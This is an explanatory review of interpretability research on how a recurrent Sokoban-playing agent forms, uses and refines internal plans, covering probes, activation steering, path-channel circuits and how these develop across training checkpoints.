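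The finished agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues tested for a list by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

### Probe scores in the finished agent

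For each label, a single-square (1x1) probe computes a weighted sum of the square's 32 memory channels, then picks the label with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes in unseen levels.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most squares have the label "never": roughly 83% for agent approach and 93% for box push, judging by the results of the raw-board probes. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Macro F1 averages the resulting scores over the five labels *k*:

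$$F_1(k) = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} F_1(k)$$

A probe that always answered "never" would get less than 20%, because it would score zero on all four directions. The 1x1 probes did far better:

| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 memory | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Layer 2 memory | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Layer 3 memory | 85.2% | 87.4% |
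| Raw board | 22.6% | 25.4% |

Box movements are easier to read than the agent's movements in every layer. The decoded maps also contain more mistakes about the agent's walking than about the boxes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and then adds the walking needed to push the boxes along them.

The raw-board baseline is easy to beat because a 1x1 probe on the board receives only the contents of its own square, so it has to give every empty floor square the same answer. When the researchers also gave the probes the eight neighbouring squares, the baseline rose to 46% for agent approach and 52% for box push. Probes on the network's memory reached about 89% and 94%. The gap is still large, but some of it could come from the architecture, since even a DRC with random weights mixes information from many squares. Probing an untrained network would show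 how much.

A high score might also reflect only the next move or two, which any network that chooses moves must represent in some form. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation in a fully trained DRC, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan represented in their own network predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance.

### How the plan changes from tick to tick

Bush and colleagues ran the probes after every tick and watched the finished agent's plan develop. In one level they designed, the plan after the first tick pushes a box down a short corridor to a target, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the following ticks, the agent replaces this route with a longer one that avoids the corridor. In another level, for the first three ticks, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, even though it is the only target one of them can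 reach. By the fifth tick, the plan sends the other box to a different target.

Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several can grow during the same tick. They form even when the researchers remove the agent from the board. In some of these levels the plan later disappears, and the researchers do not know why.

Bush and colleagues also changed some boards partway through an episode. When they added a wall across the planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched its plan to that route in three of five examples. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. They picked these levels as illustrations, so the counts do not measure how often the network replans in general.

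The average rise in plan accuracy during thinking time is harder to interpret than these examples. Accuracy only measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, though Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of plan quality. A plan that makes the level unsolvable gets a perfect score if the agent follows it. Measuring quality would require running the decoded plan in a simulator to see whether it solves the level.

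Some of the increase may also be a start-up effect. The network begins each level with no memory of the board, but the researchers trained the probes on its memory after the third tick of each step, mostly from later in an episode. A probe may therefore do badly on the first tick simply because the memory does not yet resemble its training data.

### Probes at 50 checkpoints

The 50 checkpoints cover the first 50 million steps of training, a fifth of the full run. For each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every layer on 1,000 episodes of the agent's play and tested them on another 500. They could not reuse the finished agent's probes because the network's internal representations and the behaviour that defines the labels both change during training.

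Both concepts became readable early in training. At 50 million steps, the probes scored only somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent, so the representations apparently improved a little over the remaining 200 million. The study does not show when they improved, because it has no checkpoints between 50 million steps and the end. The finished agent's probes were also trained on three times as many episodes, which could account for a small part of the difference.

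The researchers then tested when the network became able to refine its plan. They gave each checkpoint five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and calculated how much the macro F1 rose between the first tick and the fifteenth:

$$G(t) = F_1^{\text{tick }15}(t) - F_1^{\text{tick }1}(t)$$

Here *t* is the number of environment steps before the checkpoint. This gain appeared early in training as well.

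Finally, Bush and colleagues compared both measures with the number of extra medium levels each checkpoint solved when given five thinking steps. Checkpoints with more readable plans solved more extra levels, for both concepts and in all three layers. Checkpoints whose plans improved more during thinking time also solved more extra levels. They conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra computation only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed. They take the shared timing as further evidence that the network uses these representations to plan.

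If they are right, the main parts of the planning process were in place within the first fifth of training, and the rest of the run mostly refined them.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Almost everything about a network improves during its first 50 million steps. It bumps into walls less often, estimates future reward better and solves more levels. Any two of these measures would correlate across checkpoints even if neither affected the other. The 50 checkpoints also come from one training run, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separately trained agents.

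The correlation may not last throughout training. In the separate run described in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the benefit of extra computation later faded on easier levels, whereas Bush and colleagues' probe scores were slightly higher at the end of training than at 50 million steps. If both patterns occur in the same network, plan readability and the benefit of extra computation rise together only early in training.

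The changing labels are a bigger problem. A nearly untrained agent wanders for up to 120 steps and may cross the same square several times from different sides. If its moves are close to random, a probe can't predict from its memory which side it will come from next, and would score badly even if the network represented a perfect solution. As the agent's behaviour becomes more regular, the labels become easier to predict, and the score can rise without any improvement in the network's plans. The bias can also raise the score of an agent that plays badly, because one that always walks into the nearest wall is very predictable.

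The gain *G* is better protected against this. The agent stands still during the thinking steps, so the labels are the same at the first tick and the fifteenth, and easier labels cannot produce the increase within a checkpoint. Gains are still difficult to compare across checkpoints, because a probe has little room to improve when the agent's behaviour is mostly unpredictable, and the start-up effect may also change during training.

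The count of extra levels has another problem. An appendix to the paper defines it as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps, so it does not subtract the levels that the agent solves only without them. If thinking did not help and an agent solved each level with probability *p*, independently on each attempt, it would still "gain" a share *p*(1 − *p*) of the levels, which rises from zero to 25% as *p* rises from zero to 50%. Real outcomes are much less random, but the count would still tend to grow as a weak agent became more skilled. The count in the main text could instead be the net change in levels solved, which would avoid this problem.

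Bush and colleagues steered the finished agent by adding the probes' directions to its activations, but they did not try this on earlier checkpoints. Early in training, the network could therefore have carried information about its future moves without using it to choose them.

### Controls that would help

The most informative experiment would repeat the steering at each checkpoint. If edits to the plan began to redirect the agent around when thinking steps began to help, that would greatly strengthen the case that the network was using its plans by then. A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because an early agent may play too poorly to follow any plan.

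Training several agents from different random seeds would address the shared upward trend. Suppose plans became readable after 10 million steps in one run and after 30 million in another. If the benefit of thinking shifted by a similar amount, general improvement with training time would not be enough to explain the link. Researchers could also compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints within a single run, but they would need more levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave their finished network thinking steps, the outcome changed on about 9% of levels. At that rate, chance would move the net gain on 1,000 levels by about one percentage point, which could easily hide the change from one checkpoint to the next.

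To keep the probe's task constant, researchers could label the starting positions of a fixed set of levels with solutions from the finished agent or a hand-written solver, then test whether each checkpoint's memory predicts those solutions. This would miss an early agent's plans if they differ from the chosen solutions, so it should supplement the original test. Retraining raw-board probes at every checkpoint would also show how much of the rise comes from more predictable behaviour.

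It would also help to score the predictions separately by how far ahead they reach. An early rise limited to the next two or three moves would be weak evidence of planning, but a rise at 20 moves would be much harder to explain without it.

Researchers may also be able to avoid retraining probes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their fully trained network stores future moves in particular channels of its hidden state. Researchers could read those channels at earlier checkpoints, although a channel that holds plans at the end of training may have had another use at the start.

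### AI researchers given the same question

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used the Sokoban work to test whether AI systems can do research without a numerical target. Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban paper. Their system, Station, is a simulated research community in which six language-model agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung gave the six agents the game, one trained Sokoban agent and the question of whether Sokoban agents of this kind form internal plans. They withheld the original paper and disabled web access.

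Du and Chung divided the paper's main findings into 11 parts and checked how many of those parts Station's final reports both stated and supported with evidence. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 75.8%. It recovered 99.1% of the findings about probes, 63.9% of those about how plans form and 60.5% of those about interventions. It did not discover that plans grow from both boxes and targets. The score fell to 57.9% when Du and Chung removed regular self-reviews and a supervisor that discourages agents from abandoning a line of research too soon. The other AI research systems they tested recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%.

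The near-perfect score on probes suggests that the plan representation is fairly easy to find and does not depend on one team's analysis choices. However, the exercise is weaker as a replication because some of the language models may have seen the findings. The original paper appeared in April 2025, and the models' training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the other systems recovered little using the same models, and so did asking the models directly. The scoring also required experimental evidence for each finding.

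The experiment provides no evidence about when plans emerge. The AI researchers had only one trained agent to study, and none of the 11 findings concerns timing. They also wrote 24 research proposals that went beyond the original paper, but one of its authors scored three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details. Du and Chung report no new findings about the Sokoban agent.

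## Whether agents use the plans that probes read

A probe can show that a network carries information about its future moves, but not that the network uses this information to choose them. A DRC could plausibly carry it because the network must also estimate the reward still to come. Every step reduces the reward, so that estimate depends on how many steps remain. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a linear probe could recover at least 95% of the variance in this estimate from activations averaged over the board. They suspect that the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on. A map of the agent's route would therefore help the value head even if the policy head did not use it.

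A network might form such a map early in training to predict reward, and only start using it to choose moves much later. Planning may therefore begin after a probe first succeeds, or before that if the network plans in a form that a linear probe misses.

The three Sokoban studies that edit activations to test whether agents use their plans all edit networks that have finished training. Their results therefore concern what a trained agent does with its plan, not when during training it began using one.

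### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues reused the weights of their single-square probes. They took a probe's weights for a label *k*, such as "right" or "never", as a vector *w* and added it to the memory values *g* at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for label *k* by the squared length of *w*, whatever the score was before.

They tested the edit on two kinds of handmade level, with 200 levels each (25 designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions). In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. In a Box-Shortcut level, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short option.

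To make the agent take the long route, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

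| Layer edited | Agent routes, trained probe | Agent routes, random vector | Box routes, trained probe | Box routes, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, probably because each level offers only two sensible routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one tends to send it along the long one. Success rates also varied widely among the five random vectors. For agent routes in layer 3, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, so at least one random vector must have worked in more than half of the levels while another worked in very few. The most convincing result is for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The gap between probe and random vectors is much smaller in layer 1.

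The researchers supplied a direction for only one square of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the plan decoded four steps later follows the long route, including squares they did not edit. Only the unedited squares are informative, because editing a square automatically changes the probe's output there.

Bush and colleagues also varied the edits. Weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones harmed the agent's play, probably by pushing its activations outside the range it had learned to handle. Editing two or three squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong. When the researchers left out the "never" edits, success fell for both box routes and agent routes, but much more for agent routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's route largely by avoiding squares it represents as "never",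 and relies less on avoidance when planning routes for boxes.

### Replacing thinking time in Cutoff levels

An edit could make an agent play worse just by disrupting it, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent solve levels that it otherwise fails. They used their 200 Cutoff levels, where pushing the near box into the corridor's entrance is a mistake. The agent always fails these levels without thinking steps.

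The diagram shows two edits in a simplified Cutoff level. The arrow replaces the contents of the edited square and shows the direction the researchers add there.

```
 Agent-Only       Box-Only
  ########        ########
  #  #####        #  #####
  #  #####        #  #####
  #AB> BT#        #A^T BT#
  #  #####        #  #####
  ########        ########
```

The Agent-Only edit adds the vector for the agent stepping onto the mouth of the corridor as it enters, while the Box-Only edit adds the vector for pushing the near box up, out of the way. A third edit combines the two. The researchers repeat the edit at every tick until the agent moves that box, and count a success if the agent solves the level.

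These edits let the agent solve levels that would otherwise have required thinking time. The Agent-Only result is more interesting because the edit adds only that the agent will later walk through the corridor's mouth, and nothing about the near box. The network must still infer that a box at the mouth would be in the way. In the corridor experiments with thinking steps, the agent likewise changed its first push once its planned route had extended back to the mouth.

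Agent-Only edits were highly successful in layer 2, where Box-Only edits did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, Box-Only edits worked much better than Agent-Only ones. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so layer 3 is too late to add information about the agent's route.

These results show that the network uses information about its future route, but they don't settle how. A heuristic that marks the squares the agent must cross could explain the corridor results without planning. It could also explain these results, because the Agent-Only edit would add a mark.

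### A smaller edit on ordinary hard levels

Handmade levels are easy to interpret, but they may also be unusually easy to steer. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested about 24,000 edits on standard hard levels. They looked for the smallest change to the activations *h* that would raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level α. If *p* is the probe's weight vector for that direction, the edited activations are

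$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit adds just enough of *p* to reach α. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other labels to zero. Adding a fixed vector, as Bush and colleagues did, can overshoot at one square and fall short at another. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed the more precise method to see an effect on hard levels.

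They measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The average covers all alternative directions they tried. The best case counts a position as a success if any of its three alternatives works without an obvious deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movements | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
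| Direction of agent movements | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed not to follow edits that would leave a box against a wall when it later needed to move the box away. This could happen if the network checked each push against the rest of its plan. But the best-case measure also gives the edit three chances. Three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so a best-case score of 82.5% is not evidence that such deadlocks explain the failures.

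The researchers also suggest that the resistance may simply have been a malfunction caused by contradictory activations. They edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the activations at other squares still represented the old plan. The network can also return to its old plan or replace the edited plan with a better one. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed edited box directions for four steps, then switched to a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped.

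The low scores for agent movements may not contradict Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, because the networks and the tests differ. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent has a workable second path, and the researchers suppress the entire first path at every step. On a hard level, the agent may be about to push a box, and most other directions make no sense. Taufeeque and colleagues also steered their own agent with its movement probe when the agent had two equally good paths to a single box. They conclude that the network follows its plan for the boxes when it has one and uses the agent's planned route as secondary guidance.

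Edits based on the agent-movement probe rarely change what the finished agent does on hard levels, even though the probe's F1 of 72.3% looks like good evidence of a plan. Edits based on the next-box probe work even less often, although that probe is slightly more accurate. A researcher who tracked only the agent-movement probe during training could easily be misled. Of the two kinds of plan that Bush and colleagues tracked across checkpoints, the box plan is therefore the better candidate for dating when planning emerged, though its probe scores still don't show when the network began to use it.

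### Where plans are readable and where edits work

The layer with the best probe score is not always the best place to steer the agent. Bush and colleagues found this in a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move. After its 100 million training steps, probes could read its box plans in layers 6, 7 and 8, somewhat more accurately in layer 8 than in layer 6. But edits to box routes succeeded far more often in layer 6. The researchers suggest that the network changes its box plan only in layer 6, although later layers also represent it. Edits to the agent's own route worked better in later layers, which may convert the box plan into moves.

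They found a larger mismatch in a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory. Its box plans became easier to read until about layer 10, and its agent routes until about layer 16. Yet edits in both kinds of level were very successful in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate. For this network and the DRC(9,1), the researchers had to make the vectors four times as strong. They think the first layer forms a rough plan that later layers refine. An edit there can influence all later computation, whereas an edit to a finished plan may come after the network has used it.

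The ResNet result has another possible explanation. The first layer is close to the input, so an edit there might change what the network represents about the board instead of its plan. If the "never" vector resembled the signal for a wall, it would make the short route appear blocked, and the agent would take the long one. Random vectors do not rule this out, because they are unlikely to resemble that signal. Probing the edited activations for walls would be a simple check.

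During training, a rising probe score in the layer where probes read the plan best might therefore track a copy of the plan that has little influence on the agent's moves. Researchers would need to find the layers where editing the plan changes the agent's moves at each checkpoint, since the network may move its planning from one layer to another as it learns.

### Editing channels directly

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the fully trained DRC(3,3) without using probes. They had identified path channels, which each represent future movements in a particular direction, and they changed these channels' values directly. Across 10,000 moves, they measured how often this made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. The table compares the results with the best-case scores for the earlier probes.

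| Movements edited | Probe | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent | 20.7% ± 0.7 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |

They attribute the difference to how probes learn. Training rewards a probe for accurate predictions, so it gives weight to any channel that helps, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose channel *a* affects the agent's move and channel *b* only rises and falls with it. A probe can use both equally well for prediction. But when the smallest edit raises the probe's score, the share of the increase that comes from changing *a* is

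$$\frac{p_a^2}{p_a^2 + p_b^2}$$

where *p* is the probe's weight on each channel. With equal weights, half of the increase comes from *b* and does nothing to the move. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also pushes *b* to values that may never have occurred in training.

For agent movements, the advantage of direct edits is large, so the low probe score understated how much the network uses its planned walking route. The channel score is probably still too low, because the planned route matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moves when it was. For box movements, the error margins overlap, so these results do not establish that direct edits are better. The levels may also have differed in difficulty, since the probe tests used hard levels and the 2025 experiments used medium ones unless otherwise stated.

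The highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from two groups of channels that represent only the agent's next move. Any network that chooses moves must have such a signal, whether or not it plans. A strong causal effect is therefore evidence of planning only if the same representation also predicts moves much further ahead, as the box channels do.

The researchers also tested whether the network needs the plan it carries over from earlier moves. They erased the values that selected channels had stored over several moves and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

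In one handmade level, researchers wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the network's memory. The complete routes were 13 and 7 squares long. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter needed two, it chose the shorter. The network evidently continued from the routes in its memory, because if it had planned from scratch, it should have chosen the shorter route both times.

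The researchers also edited activations to test whether the network drops routes because of obstacles. Doing so would be part of evaluating a plan, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. The researchers searched 512 levels for steps at which the activation for a planned move fell by more than half after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative, as happens when a route runs into a wall. They then made the negative value positive. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for nearer ones, where negative values also have other functions. The negative value usually seems to make the network abandon part of a route, at least for distant moves.

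### Testing for use at each checkpoint

None of the three Sokoban studies reports repeating these edits at successive checkpoints, which is what dating the use of plans would require. The result at checkpoint *t* could be the success rate of edits based on the plan minus that of random edits of the same size:

$$U(t) = P_{\text{plan}}(t) - P_{\text{random}}(t)$$

Subtracting the random edits is especially important early in training, when almost any disturbance might change what a weak agent does. Besides retraining the probes, researchers would have to retune the edit strength at each checkpoint, because the typical size of the activations can change. If they edited channels instead, they could look for suitable ones at each checkpoint with the automatic labelling method from Taufeeque et al. (2025). That method is imperfect, as it recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with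 an F1 of 73.7%.

An edit could fail in a Shortcut level because the long route is too difficult for the agent. To rule this out, researchers could block the short route in each level with a real wall and include only the levels that the checkpoint then solves.

The Agent-Only edit in Cutoff levels would be particularly useful. It targets a square the agent will enter only after dealing with the near box, so if the edit changed the first push, the effect would involve more than a signal for the next move. Researchers could score that push alone, so an agent from early in training would not have to finish the level.

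If *U* rose together with the probe scores, that would support Bush and colleagues' view that the agent used its plan representations as they formed. If the probe scores rose millions of steps before *U* did, the network probably represented its future route before using it to choose moves. Researchers could then edit the represented route at those early checkpoints and see whether the value estimate changed while the agent's moves stayed the same.

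## How the planning circuit forms in a Sokoban network's weights

Editing a network's activations can show that it uses a plan, but not how it makes one. The weights determine how the plan is made, so a researcher who knows which weights are involved can look through the training checkpoints to see when they developed. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in their trained DRC(3,3) in their 2025 work on path channels, published at ICLR in 2026. They then tracked one part of it through training.

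### Path channels

The network's three layers have 96 output channels in total. The researchers inspected each one by hand and sorted them by what their activations indicate:

| Group | What activation at a square indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave the square in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave the square in one particular direction | 10 |
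| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Erasing them cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the other 37.

Each direction has several box channels, partly because the network plans over two time spans. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term channel for "right" holds the first push and suppresses the short-term channel for "down". A long-term channel for "down" holds the second push until the first is done, when it moves to the short-term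 channel for "down".

Researchers who label channels by hand may see what they hope to see, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels with a regression. They could predict the activations of the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 66% from the contents of the board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The correlation was 21% with the contents of the board alone, so the channels hold much more than a copy of the position.

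### Building a route for one box

The diagram below is an idealized version of one of their test levels, with one box (B), one target (T) and two equally short routes between them. The other three grids show the box-movement channels at successive stages. An arrow means the agent would push the box off that square in that direction, and a plus sign means the "down" and "right" channels are both active.

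```
 Board      Started    Extended   Chosen
#######    #######    #######    #######
#     #    #     #    #     #    #     #
# B   #    # +   #    # +>v #    # v   #
#     #    #   v #    # v v #    # v   #
#   T #    #  >T #    # >>T #    # >>T #
#     #    #     #    #     #    #     #
#######    #######    #######    #######
```

The encoder places the first arrows. It consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear step, so the researchers could multiply its filters together with the next layer's to get 9-by-9 filters that act directly on the picture of the board. The filters leading to the "right" channels respond to a box on the square itself or to a target a little further right, so routes start from both the box and the target.

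Other filters then lengthen these routes. Let *R* and *D* be the activations for "right" and "down", and let *x* count squares from left to right. Leaving out the gates and the turns, the next value of *R* is roughly

$$R'(x,y) = s\,R(x,y) + a\,R(x-1,y) + b\,R(x+1,y) - k\,D(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

The weights *a* and *b* belong to the plan extension kernels. If *a* is positive, an arrow pointing right produces another on the square ahead, extending a route forward from the box. If *b* is positive, it produces another on the square behind, extending a route backward from the target. Turn kernels produce arrows that point in a different direction. For example, an arrow pointing down can produce one pointing right on the square below, where the box would arrive. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

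These filters encode how a push changes a box's position. They amount to part of a world model, or transition model, even though the network was not given one during training.

On their own, the extension kernels would extend a route past the target or into a wall. The term *e*, which comes from the encoder and the entity channels, prevents this by adding negative values at those squares. In this network the output gate can be negative, so an activation can count against a move as well as for it.

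The weight *k* belongs to the winner-takes-all mechanism. At the box's square, it makes "down" and "right" each subtract from the other, while *s* makes each reinforce itself. A small initial advantage therefore grows until only one direction remains. In the test level, "down" has the advantage because its channels reinforce themselves more strongly than those for "right". This competition ends on the sixth tick, during the agent's second step. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

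The network must also turn the box's route into moves. Agent-movement channels copy the route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes, and extend a walking path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then select the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the policy head reads it. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions and cancels the planned moves that the agent has already made.

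### Backing out of a dead end

In another of their levels, on a 20-by-20 board, the network chooses the wrong route. It extends a route backward from the target until it reaches a fork. The route can continue straight up, with the box coming from above, or turn left, with the box coming from the left. Straight extension is stronger, so the network follows the upward route, which hits a wall, turns, and then hits a second wall.

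At the second wall, the output gate produces a strongly negative value. The extension kernels copy negative values along a route just as they copy positive ones. This route grew backward, so its far end is where the box would come from, and the forward kernels carry the negative value from there toward the fork. The upward route weakens, the leftward route replaces it, and the network eventually connects the leftward route to the one growing from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network kept the upward route and planned to push the box through the wall.

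The same edit also usually preserved long-term routes on ordinary levels. Because pruning reuses the extension kernels, a network that can extend routes and give obstacles negative values can also prune routes, so it does not have to learn a separate mechanism for backtracking during training.

The extension kernels also help explain why the network fails on very large boards. Its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, which was far enough for the 10-by-10 boards it trained on. The researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

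A small change could matter this much because its effect compounds with each square. If each square passed on 80% of the signal, less than 4% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would leave 54%, while multiplying them by 1.4 would make the signal and any errors in it grow with distance. However, scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling all the weights that update the hidden state, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the extension kernels.

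### How complete the explanation is

The tidy pattern of forward and backward extension comes from averages over many filters. The paper shows the individual filters that extend downward routes, and most do not match the ideal pattern. According to the paper, most of the mismatched filters have the same pattern, but shifted or with a square or two added.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers also cannot explain how it decides when to switch. They understand how the network plans a route for a single box much better than how it coordinates four boxes.

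Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic design in four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random seeds. They labelled channels automatically by testing how well each channel's activations separated squares where a given move would happen from squares where it would not. Each network had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, including both short-term and long-term channels. All four had forward and backward extension kernels. The researchers report the winner-takes-all pattern in "most" of the networks in the paper's text, but in all of them in a figure caption.

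These networks are all DRCs, whose filters move information one square at a time. The replication therefore shows that training reliably finds this solution in a DRC, but a network with a different structure might plan in another way. The replication also covers only fully trained networks, so it does not show whether the parts form in the same order or at the same time in each run.

### Winner-takes-all weights during training

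For the original network, the researchers measured the weights between short-term box-movement channels across checkpoints. The *self* average covers connections between channels for the same direction, such as "down" to "down", and the *cross* average covers connections between channels for different directions, such as "down" to "right". A winner-takes-all mechanism requires *self* to be positive and *cross* to be negative.

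Both averages stayed near zero for the first 10 million environment steps. Between 10 and 19 million steps, *self* became positive and *cross* became negative. Both kept growing in magnitude over the rest of the 2-billion-step run, with *self* reaching about 0.5 and *cross* about −0.2.

The researchers summarized the pattern with a normalized score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

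This score was about −1 early in training and reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the run. They describe the change as a rapid phase transition. But the score is insensitive to the strength of the weights. Whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and the score is exactly +1. When both signs are reversed, it is exactly −1. Some invented values show the effect:

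| Self | Cross | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | +0.001 | −1 |
| +0.001 | +0.001 | 0 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | +1 |
| +0.05 | −0.02 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |

Between the first and third rows, each weight changes by only 0.002, but the score covers its entire range. Between the third and last rows, *self* grows 500-fold and *cross* 200-fold, while the score stays the same. The sharp curve and the smooth growth therefore reflect the same event, in which two averages passed through zero at around the same time and then kept growing.

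A score of +1 shows that the connections have the right signs, but they may still be too weak for the network to settle on one of two routes. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.6 at a square and "right" has 0.5. With weights of +0.001 and −0.001, the connections add 0.0002 to the gap between the two activations on the next pass. With weights of +0.5 and −0.2, they add 0.07, which is 350 times as much.

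The early score of −1 may be due to chance. The network's weights start as random numbers centred on zero, so an average over many of them will be tiny and could have either sign. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the score indicates, if anything, the opposite pattern, in which different directions excite each other. The checkpoints of the other four networks could test whether chance explains the score. If it does, some of those networks should start near +1 or somewhere between −1 and +1.

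An average near zero also doesn't prove that the individual weights are small, because positive and negative weights can cancel. The researchers chose the channels by what they do in the finished network, so at 5 million steps a channel that would later represent "down" may have represented something else, and other channels may have held whatever plan the network had.

A falling learning rate partly explains the slow growth after 19 million steps. The researchers lowered the rate steadily over the run, to a hundredth of its initial value by the end, so the same training signal changed the weights less and less. But the rate had fallen by only about 1% at 19 million steps and by half at 1 billion, so this cannot explain much of the difference between the first 19 million steps and the next hundred million.

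The weight timeline and the effect of forced thinking steps can be compared because both come from the same training setup. The effect kept growing until about 200 million steps into training, long after the winner-takes-all signs were in place, so the right signs alone did not give the network the full benefit of extra computation. It may also have needed stronger connections, longer routes, or better control of its own moves.

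A more direct test would be to remove the connections between directions at each checkpoint and measure how many more levels the agent fails. If removing them caused few extra failures at 19 million steps but many at 100 million, the mechanism would have become useful gradually, regardless of the normalized score.

### The order of forward and backward extension

The appendix that reports this timeline also states that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all connections, which select between routes, emerge in distinct phases. However, it gives measurements only for the winner-takes-all connections, so the reported results don't show when the extension kernels formed or which came first.

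The *self* average does not provide the missing information. Connections from "right" to "right" include the extension kernels, so if the average covers whole filters, it mixes the weights *s*, *a* and *b* from the simplified equation. Its rise between 10 and 19 million steps could come from squares reinforcing themselves, from routes getting longer, or from both. The average also gives forward and backward extension equal weight, so it cannot show which formed first.

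Probes don't provide evidence about the order either. Bush and colleagues observed routes growing from boxes and from targets only in their finished agent. They measured probe accuracy at earlier checkpoints, but it could rise whether the routes grew from boxes or from targets.

Backward extension may be useful first, because a route that grows back from a target brings an arrow to the box's square, where it can immediately influence the first push. A route that grows forward from a box reaches the target at its far end, and the network then seems to need a way to send this information back to the box before it can affect the push. Backward extension could help without this extra step. This argument is only about usefulness, and training might still strengthen both together, particularly since many early successes involve boxes one or two squares from a target, where the two kinds of extension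 barely differ.

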